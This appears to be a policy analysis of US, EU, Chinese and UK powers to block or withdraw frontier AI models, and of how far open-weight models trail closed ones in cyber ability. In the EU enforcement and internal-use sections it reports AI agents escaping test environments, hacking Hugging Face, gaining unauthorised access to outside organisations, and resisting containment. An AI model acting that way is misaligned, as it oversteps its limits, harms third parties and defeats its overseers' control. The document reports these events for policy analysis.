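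Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators should already have tested the model before the outsider did. They would be well placed to check the developer's claim, because other evaluators working inside rival companies could try the same attack there. The Commerce Secretary could then block the model for failing the standards, without waiting for an emergency. However, most of the act would take effect only 18 months after it became law. Until then the secretary would have little except the emergency halt, which the Jacobs release describes as a power for "serious and immediate danger", and a disputed laboratory result might not be enough to justify using it.

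The Kill Switch Act would instead give the decision to the homeland security secretary, who could act quickly because the bill requires consultation with two other officials but apparently not their agreement. According to its sponsors' summary, the test is whether the system "can cause catastrophic harm". That wording alone could cover a model with a dangerous ability that nobody is likely to misuse, although Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the power as one for certain emergencies. Slowing a model down would also do little to prevent misuse, because a criminal may need only a few answers. A slowdown makes more sense for a model that is acting on its own across thousands of computers.

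Under Anthropic's draft, government lawyers would have to take the tester's evidence to a judge. Courts can issue temporary orders within days, so a block before Monday is possible. But the developer could present its evidence about the rival models, and a judge who was unsure whether the risk was imminent should let the launch proceed. Of the five proposals, this one best protects the developer against a false alarm and gives officials the least room to act on incomplete evidence.

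Under current law, Commerce could send an is-informed letter immediately, without a hearing or published evidence. The letter would formally apply only to foreign users, and its legal basis would be doubtful. Any of the five proposals could also stop sales to Americans.

If the company planned to publish the weights, a licence requirement or a block before release could still work, but a shutdown order after release would not reach other people's copies. The Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut a system down. Read literally, this might therefore prevent them from publishing the weights of any model the Act covers. The July FRONTIER text treats publishing a model's weights as an example of a significant change that calls for reassessing its catastrophic risk, which seems a more careful approach.

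### Acting early and preventing abuse

Supporters of a blocking power argue that the government should not have to wait for a disaster. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff compares AI to social media, where he thinks Congress failed by letting companies regulate themselves. He wants independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks. According to Capitol Releases, Caleb Knapp of the advocacy group Secure AI Now said federal standards for testing models before release would ideally have been in place a year earlier.

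The case for acting early is particularly strong when the harm would be irreversible. A government can compensate a developer for a wrongful delay, at least in principle, but it can't recall published weights or undo a successful attack on a power grid. Developers also know more about their models than officials do, and they have a commercial reason to launch before a rival.

Opponents can accept that models are dangerous and still worry about who would hold the power to block them. All three Commerce bills rely on a department run by a political appointee. The July FRONTIER text also lets the commerce secretary choose the under secretary who would write the rules, and it doesn't mention Senate confirmation. An official could help a favoured company by delaying a competitor's model for three months and citing safety, and outsiders would struggle to prove the real motive. SAFE's power over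 the pace of development would be even more useful to such an official, because it could determine which company reached a new capability first.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this fear easier to understand. If the same administration had held a clear power to block models in February, it could have threatened Anthropic's whole business instead of its government contracts. But the administration shut down Fable 5 in June without a new statute. Without legislation, developers would remain exposed to a power with no published standard and almost no judicial review, so a well-drafted law might reduce the risk of abuse.

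In June 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a government power to block models, with protections against its arbitrary use. Such protections usually delay action. A hearing lets the developer correct a mistake by officials, but if the officials are right, it keeps a dangerous model available for longer. A high standard of proof makes favouritism harder, but it would also prevent officials from acting on a serious warning they have not yet confirmed.

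Anthropic's October draft strongly favoured protecting developers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and suggests that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. He also argues that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. This would be true if a court treated the new procedure as the only way to block a model, since Commerce could then no longer do so by letter. If Commerce kept its export powers, the bill would add a second way to block a model and would protect developers much less.

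Anthropic has an obvious interest in a law that makes its products hard to block, but it also has a reasonable complaint about an order that took its models offline without written evidence. The requirement to go to court is better than its critics admit, because a judge is best placed to notice when officials are punishing a company they dislike. It also resembles the safeguard that the Supreme Court required for film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland*, so it might help the law survive a First Amendment challenge. The requirement that the catastrophe be imminent is harder to defend, because a model that will probably help criminals attack hospitals sometime next year is dangerous even if nobody can name a date.

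A law could let officials stop a model immediately for a short time, perhaps a week or two, and require them to persuade a judge before extending the ban. A false alarm would still block the developer's model, but only briefly. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a similar temporary power. The main weakness is that even a short ban can hurt a company badly if a competitor launches in the same week, and officials might learn to threaten bans in negotiations.

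Even completely fair officials could cause delays, because the regulator may have too few people to test every new model. In MONITOR's system, the developer would have to wait if testing ran late. According to a critique by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI's policy blueprint from June proposes compulsory testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the centre could not block a model, and a developer could release one if the tests missed a deadline. The institute points out that the centre's capacity limits how effective such a requirement can be. An understaffed regulator would either hold back harmless models or let dangerous ones through, so funding for testers may matter as much as the wording of the law.

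MONITOR and FRONTIER would use private evaluators, which would ease the shortage of government staff. But an evaluator that depends on AI companies for its income has a reason to be lenient. The July FRONTIER text includes conflict-of-interest rules to prevent this, and an evaluator could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. Evaluators would not be licensed under Anthropic's draft, so they would not face this penalty.

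These laws would work well only if officials knew what would justify an order. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* (2026) criticises recent proposals for leaving the triggers for an emergency shutdown undefined and assuming that someone will recognise an imminent catastrophe. The July FRONTIER text does specify numbers of casualties and a dollar amount. These figures make the size of the harm fairly clear, but officials would still have to estimate how likely it was, which was also the difficult part of the Fable 5 dispute.

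### State powers in California and New York

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act gives state officials a general power to stop a model's release. Both mainly require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Sen. Scott Wiener's office described SB 53 as a transparency requirement while it was still a bill, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. California can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but a developer that honestly discloses a serious risk and follows its own published framework can still launch the model.

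California's SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In November 2026 his administration recommended compulsory safety standards, and *Bureau of AI* includes California among the governments considering emergency shutdowns, but neither measure is law.

A state such as California that adopted this power might in practice control releases nationwide, because few developers would give up its customers and some might find it impractical to make a separate version for one state. None of the three Commerce bills would override stronger state laws, so a developer could have federal approval and still face a state ban. Other drafts would prevent that. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted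 a blocking power, a duty of care for AI companies, and an override of state AI laws.

### Prospects in Congress

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. The July FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors released its draft text only on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, so they will almost certainly have to start again in the new Congress.

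Democrats will then control Congress, which should help Trahan and Schiff, but President Trump can veto what Congress passes. Some Republicans support a narrower power. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee considering the FRONTIER Act, has said he favours a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). That may be an easier compromise than licensing, since a company could launch without permission and officials would intervene only in an emergency. But it would give officials no new way to delay a model like Fable 5 while experts worked out whether there was an emergency, so they would probably still use export law for that.

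## Powers in the European Union, China and the United Kingdom

The European Union already has the kind of law that the US Congress is still debating. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand that a developer withdraw a frontier model from the European market. China decides which models its public may use and is tightening its rules on sending AI technology abroad. The United Kingdom relies mostly on developers' cooperation. None of the three can make an American company keep serving its customers if the US government forbids it.

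### The EU's path to withdrawing a model

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that they could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Developers don't need permission to launch these models, but they must notify the Commission, test the models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

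According to the law firm Orrick (2024), national authorities enforce most of the AI Act, but only the Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. An investigation would normally start with a request for information, which must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline (European Commission, *Article 91*). If the response doesn't settle the matter, the AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do it. The evaluators can ask for API access or the source code (European Commission, *Article 92*).

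The Commission can then "request" three kinds of measures from the developer where "necessary and appropriate", according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. It can ask the developer to comply with basic duties, such as documentation. It can ask for steps to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

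Article 93 sets no specific condition for withdrawing a model, even though that is the harshest measure it allows. Read literally, it would let the Commission withdraw a model for poor paperwork without evaluating it. A court probably wouldn't accept that, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate, but the drafting leaves the Commission and developers unsure how much evidence a withdrawal needs.

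*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that a developer that refuses a "request" risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can't itself switch off a model on an American server, so a company that wanted to resist could keep selling and contest the fine later.

A negotiated outcome seems more likely. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue", in which the developer may offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare the matter closed. Anthropic's June settlement with Commerce was similar in substance, but Commerce did not declare the matter closed.

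Article 94 gives developers the same right to be heard that manufacturers have under EU product-safety law. Officials must state the exact grounds for a measure, explain how to appeal, and normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency they can act first, but they must then hear the developer as soon as possible. Anthropic had no such hearing in June. The Commission must share its preliminary findings before it imposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine.

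### Enforcement since August

The Commission's powers took effect on schedule, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

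The first serious test concerns two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

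Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

As of early December 2026, the European Commission has not opened a formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic. It told Bloomberg it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

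Lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. The Commission's strongest counterargument is Article 55, which requires developers to reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. But the exemption expressly mentions testing before a model reaches the market, so the Commission could lose this argument. It would then have little power over a dangerous model that a company was still testing or kept for its own staff.

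The AI Office also has limited capacity. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office can hire outside experts, but RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to give it access because it is a regulator.

### China: registration at home

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, this covers most general chatbots. The provincial office reviews the provider's materials before the national regulator does. A company that builds a product on an already registered model usually goes through a simpler local procedure.

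Much of the assessment is about what the model will write. Under the 2024 technical standard, providers had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions on 31 risks, including subversion of state power, discrimination and infringement of privacy. At least 90% of the answers in a sample had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set it should answer, so a developer couldn't pass by making it refuse everything.

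China's registration requirement works much like a licence, because a provider that launches without registering risks an order to suspend the service. The regulator can also have foreign services blocked if they break the rules. But a company doesn't have to register a model it uses only internally or offers only abroad. China regulates transfers abroad under a different law.

### China: the draft export list

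China has long kept a list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list (商务部, 2026). The public could comment until 15 November, and no final version is known as of early December.

The draft would ban exports of models trained on what China classes as "core data", technology for generating malicious code with AI, and high-performance agents built mainly for the military, critical infrastructure or sensitive government work. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), core model technology would need a licence if it met any one of three thresholds: 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), or a world top-ten ranking for capability. The first two are easy to check, but the third depends on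 whose ranking officials use, and a model could drop out of the top ten when a rival launches.

The ministry's approach to API access is the opposite of the one behind the June order. Its test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) reports that companies could therefore serve foreigners through an API, a website or an app without an export licence, even if the model itself was restricted. They would need a licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's computers. 荣 gives the example of Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, a closed model with more than two trillion parameters. Under the draft, Baidu could sell API access to a bank in Jakarta without a licence but would need one to install the model in the bank's own data centre.

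The controls would not cover weights that are already public. A company would need a licence to publish new restricted technology, but the ministry promises to grant it more or less automatically. Officials would still learn about the release in advance, and could presumably grant licences less readily later.

Some obligations already apply. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or let a foreign party take control of its owner. The ministry can require registration in other situations by sending a notice. This is somewhat like BIS's is-informed letter, except that the company only has to register, not wait for a licence. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licensing by 22 October, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, an explainer from 玉渊谭天, an account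 linked to the state broadcaster.

Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had talked with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The October draft doesn't go that far. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argued in August that the leadership wanted both openness and control and had not yet decided how to balance them, a description that fits the draft quite well.

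China can also use its review of foreign investment, even when a company has moved abroad. Manus, a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026 China's economic planning agency ordered the parties to undo the deal, and in August Manus said it was independent again.

A general AI law could add further powers. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft on its legislative plan in 2023.

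### The United Kingdom

Britain has no equivalent of Article 93 of the EU AI Act. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models before and after launch with developers' consent, but it can't order a company to delay a release or fix a fault. Developers may cooperate partly because it lacks such powers, since they can show it an unfinished model without handing evidence to a regulator. If the institute found something alarming and the developer disagreed, ministers would have to look for a power to act in laws that Parliament wrote for other purposes.

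Under the Export Control Act 2002, UK ministers can require a licence to send goods abroad or to transfer technology electronically. They can add items to the control list fairly quickly, as they did in 2024 for some quantum computers and chip technologies. For certain military and weapons uses, officials can tell an exporter that an unlisted item needs a licence. These powers could stop a London developer from sending weights overseas, but applying them to API access would raise the same doubts as in the United States. The Act also protects making information available to the public unless a restriction is necessary, so the publisher of an open-weight model could use this protection to argue against a restriction.

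The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or undo acquisitions that threaten national security, and issue interim orders while they investigate. It covers assets as well as companies. In 2022 ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, and they could block a licence for model weights in the same way. The Act would be poorly suited to stopping a public launch, because officials review particular acquisitions and would have to treat each customer's subscription as one.

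Both laws are more useful against a developer based in Britain, such as Google DeepMind, than against Anthropic or OpenAI, which can serve British customers from computers in the United States.

### How specific and how open the powers are

| Power | Written for AI? | What it can stop | Published standard | Developer's protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 93 | Yes | Supply in the EU | Yes, but broad | Normally a hearing first, then the courts |
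| China, registration | Yes | Public services in China | Yes, with numerical tests | Can correct and resubmit; appeals are possible but difficult |
| China, draft export list | AI entries on a general list | Transfers abroad, but not API access | Yes, mostly numerical | Public comment on the list |
| UK, institute testing | Yes | Nothing | None that binds developers | Can decline |
| UK, export and investment laws | No | Exports and acquisitions | Control lists and a broad security test | Appeal or judicial review |
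| US, June order | No | Foreign access, and in practice all access | No | No hearing; very limited review |

A government power can be written specifically for AI without being open. The White House's voluntary framework, for example, is entirely about frontier models but remains unpublished. China's draft list gives companies more warning than Anthropic had in June, and the ministry consulted leading firms before publishing it. But publishing a list is only part of an open procedure, and a Chinese developer that thinks officials have misapplied the list has much less chance of winning in court than a European one.

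The EU's procedure is the most open of these and probably the slowest. To act within a day or two of a model being found dangerous, the Commission would have to invoke the emergency exception, which it has never used against a model.

### When Washington cuts off a model

In June, citizens of allied countries lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. Within days, G7 leaders met in Evian, France. According to RUSI, European leaders met Trump, Amodei and other AI executives there but did not discuss the order, and the meeting was inconclusive. The AI Act did not help because it lets the Commission remove a model from the European market but not keep one available there.

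Governments could ask for exemptions. The second letter shows that Commerce will grant them, but the department put American organisations first, and Anthropic's foreign partners had to wait. The EU could also threaten to retaliate under its Anti-Coercion Instrument, which allows trade restrictions against a country that uses economic pressure to change European policy. The June order did not require Europe to change any policy, so it would be a poor case for using that law.

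Customers can seek protection from their suppliers. Microsoft, for example, has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its European cloud services. That is more than Anthropic did in June, but service could still be interrupted, especially since American export law leaves judges so little to review.

Keeping a closed model's weights on a server in Paris would prevent an instant shutdown but would not remove the legal risk, because US export rules apply to American technology abroad. The US government could still forbid the developer to update or support the model.

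Published weights are safer in this respect because those rules don't cover them and nobody can recall them. RUSI expects restrictions like the June order to push more countries towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America. Countries that adopted Chinese models would accept somewhat weaker models and depend on Beijing for the next version, but they could keep using the copies they already had.

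The most expensive option is to build a model domestically. In June the Commission announced a technological sovereignty package that includes a proposed law to expand Europe's computing infrastructure. A British group that includes BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK plans to build what it calls the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". RUSI doubts that full independence is realistic. Such a model would probably still need American-designed chips, which Washington also controls.

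Most businesses can take the cheaper precaution of testing a second supplier's model in advance and being ready to switch. That would have worked in June, when Anthropic's older models and OpenAI's stayed available. A government worried about a wider American cut-off would need a fallback from outside the United States.

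## What restricting distribution achieves, and what it leaves untouched

Hackers can just as easily download the open-weight models that foreign customers can fall back on. A ban on a closed model therefore mostly delays hackers until someone publishes an open model with similar abilities. Researchers have roughly measured this delay. Most of the other claimed effects, good and bad, have been argued for but not yet measured.

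### How far open-weight models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. For each leading open-weight model, it identifies the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights appeared on 4 November.

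The closed model that Ergo matched was Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched 177 days earlier. Kimi had passed Fable 5's score by 4 November. So even if Commerce had never lifted its June order, foreigners would have gone without that level of general ability for less than five months. But models with equal scores may not be equally good at everything. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also notes that Artificial Analysis's main index scores Fable 5 as a deployed system, with an older model answering some requests. The score may therefore understate what someone could do with Fable 5 after getting past its safeguards.

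Open-weight models seem to be further behind closed models in hacking than in general ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported Epoch AI's October estimate. On the group's index of cyber ability, the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. On its index of general ability, the average gap since January 2026 was four months.

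The UK's AI Security Institute described its own summer tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short exercises, the earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On a long simulated attack, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that the institute measured for open models released between January and September 2025. But the institute warned that this did not show whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

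The answer also depends on the skill. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, but trailed both on a test of developing working attacks. Six months is a reasonable planning figure for overall cyber ability, but a defender shouldn't count on it for any particular kind of attack.

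### What three or six months is worth to defenders

Defenders gain from the gap only if they get the better model first, as Project Glasswing's partners did with Mythos Preview in April. By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to SecureWorld's *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding*. These included a 27-year-old vulnerability in the OpenBSD operating system and 271 in an early version of the Firefox browser. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that some of the Firefox bugs were a type that is very hard to find by fuzzing, the standard technique of feeding a program large amounts of random input.

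These figures are counts of discovered flaws, but a flaw stays dangerous until people install the fix. Suppose a partner finds a flaw two weeks after getting the model, and the software's maintainers need six weeks to write and test a repair, so the update comes out at the end of week 8. A browser that updates itself is safe within days, well within a three-month (13-week) head start. A hospital that installs updates once a quarter might not be safe until week 21, which would leave it exposed for eight weeks if attackers got an equally good model after three months. If they got one after six months, the hospital would have installed the fix five weeks earlier.

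That is true only of flaws that partners find early. In this example, 19 weeks can pass between discovery and the last installation, so a 26-week head start fully protects the hospital only against flaws found in the first seven weeks.

Attackers can also work from published fixes, without waiting for an open model that finds flaws as well as Mythos does. A fix shows them where the flaw was, and working out how to exploit a flaw is much easier than finding it. In a test by Anthropic, Mythos Preview turned eight of 18 recent Firefox security fixes into working attacks without human help. An open model can do some of this too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 built attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from fixes that developers had published but users had not yet received.

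The hospital may therefore be in danger from week 8 or earlier, however long the government restricts the frontier model. A head start is most useful to people whose software updates automatically. It helps the rural hospitals and local utilities mentioned in the June executive order much less, unless someone also helps them install updates faster.

### What attackers were using in 2026

The basic case for restriction is that fewer criminals and foreign intelligence services will have the best tools while defenders fix vulnerabilities. Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work at its release but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. An attacker limited to open models therefore lacked the best tools available. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances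 Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that open models had come close enough in June to make restrictions on Mythos pointless. CAISI's finding suggests that conclusion was premature, at least for the hardest attacks.

Evidence from real attacks is less favourable to restriction. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that, as of September, software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, with no comparable rise in attacks. This is what one would hope to see if defenders were using a head start. But on 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

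The attackers used free software, designed for testing an organisation's own defences, that lets AI agents carry out an attack. The NCSC said they combined it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten passwords and keys, and the agency thought ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

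A ban on the newest closed model would have done little about these attacks. The resellers also sell access to people whom a developer would turn away, and a rule based on customers' nationality would give them more business. But the NCSC's report also gives restriction some support, because it shows that attackers quickly adopt whatever capable model they can get cheaply. They would presumably have used a stronger one if it had been just as easy to obtain. The agency didn't say how many attacks involved open models and how many involved resold access, so it is hard to judge how much tighter control of closed models would help.

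### Customers who go elsewhere

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that restrictions push users towards foreign models. The day after the June order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and advertised access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government soon published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted a model as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the timing was no coincidence. But Z.ai can't have trained the model in a day, so the order could have affected when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and how it advertised it, but not whether the model existed.

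Their most striking evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models. By their figures, Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

This is good evidence that many developers will use Chinese models, but it doesn't measure the effect of the June order. The growth began about 18 months before the order, and the article appeared less than three weeks after it. The two percentages may not be comparable, since one is a share of all traffic and the other a share among the top models. Both are based on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, so a few developers doing bulk work on a cheap model can outweigh many paying customers elsewhere.

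Price is an obvious alternative explanation. In the AISI tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Graylin and Rosenwasser don't identify any change in foreign customers' behaviour after 12 June that the existing trend doesn't explain. Without one, they can't show that the order itself drove customers away.

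If customers do switch, they may move to a model without the same safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This makes no difference to a translation business, but a ban can move some users from a service where the developer can detect misuse to one where nobody can.

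The loss of trust is plausible but harder to measure. A foreign bank that lost Fable 5 without warning has good reason to keep a second supplier, and allied governments have started looking for alternatives. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, has published a post urging its customers to use open-weight models so that they can "control their fate". The post was also marketing, and a customer who adds a backup hasn't necessarily stopped buying American models.

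### Foreign researchers

Rozenshtein warned that American developers would find it very difficult to recruit the foreign talent they depend on if a control that covered foreign employees, as the June order did, became permanent. Graylin and Rosenwasser go further, saying that such a ban denies most engineers at American labs access to their own best models. They cite the research group MacroPolo's estimate that more than two-thirds of top-tier AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad, and say that up to 70% of technical staff at leading labs are foreign-born.

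Neither figure measures how many people a ban would lock out. Someone born in India may now be an American citizen or permanent resident, whom the ban would not cover, and someone who trained in Britain may be American. The share locked out is therefore probably well below 70%, but it could still be large enough to disrupt a research team.

Commerce's later exemption for Anthropic's foreign staff shows that a government can avoid much of this harm if it plans ahead. The effect on recruitment is still a prediction, and neither article gives an example of a researcher who left or turned down a job because of the order.

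### What the developer can still do

A ban on distribution doesn't stop a developer from using the model internally. During the June restrictions, Anthropic's American staff could have kept working with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A developer can use a restricted model to write code, run experiments and help build its successor, and some of the computing power that had served customers becomes available for this work. The developer loses revenue, though, which may eventually slow it down.

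Internal use matters more as the gap widens between developers' unreleased models and the ones they sell. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models.

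The staff were also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. That would keep the models away from criminals, but it wouldn't help if the danger came from the model's own behaviour. An unreleased OpenAI model carried out the Hugging Face hack, so a ban on distributing it would not have prevented the attack. Outsiders also couldn't find faults in an internal model the way Amazon's researchers did in Fable 5.

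Anthropic largely accepted this point. A spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed early training of one recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Slower releases alone would not reduce the risks of internal use, but OpenAI's chief scientist has also proposed industry-wide limits on AI development.

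Mills's sources are anonymous, and their accounts can't show how dangerous the models are. There is much better evidence that stronger private models exist, because both companies have published mathematical results from them. These models also complicate estimates of the open-weight gap. Raschka counts from the day a closed model became public and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If so, the developer's real lead is longer than three months, but defenders get none of the extra time unless the developer shares the model or its findings.

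### Withholding without an order

Anthropic and OpenAI did share something of this kind in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics.

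In July, Anthropic had published its methods after a similar discovery. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme called HAWK and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication helped other researchers at little risk. The December findings, however, concern cryptography that people rely on now.

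The companies restricted more than an order like the one in June would have. They limited access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and said they were adding safeguards to both internal and commercial models to keep them from helping develop new attacks. They could do this without anyone having to decide whether using a model counts as an export. But outsiders have to trust them. The public can't check the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly", because they are withholding the exact dates of discovery.

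The time this gains is also uncertain. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the end of June 2027, almost seven months after the announcement, and to finish critical systems earlier. Epoch AI estimates that the cyber gap is about the same length. Open models may take longer than that to catch up in this case, since the models are unreleased, but most organisations will probably also take longer than two of the world's leading AI companies to replace their cryptography. If two companies found such weaknesses separately within months, a third could do so without seeing either one's methods.
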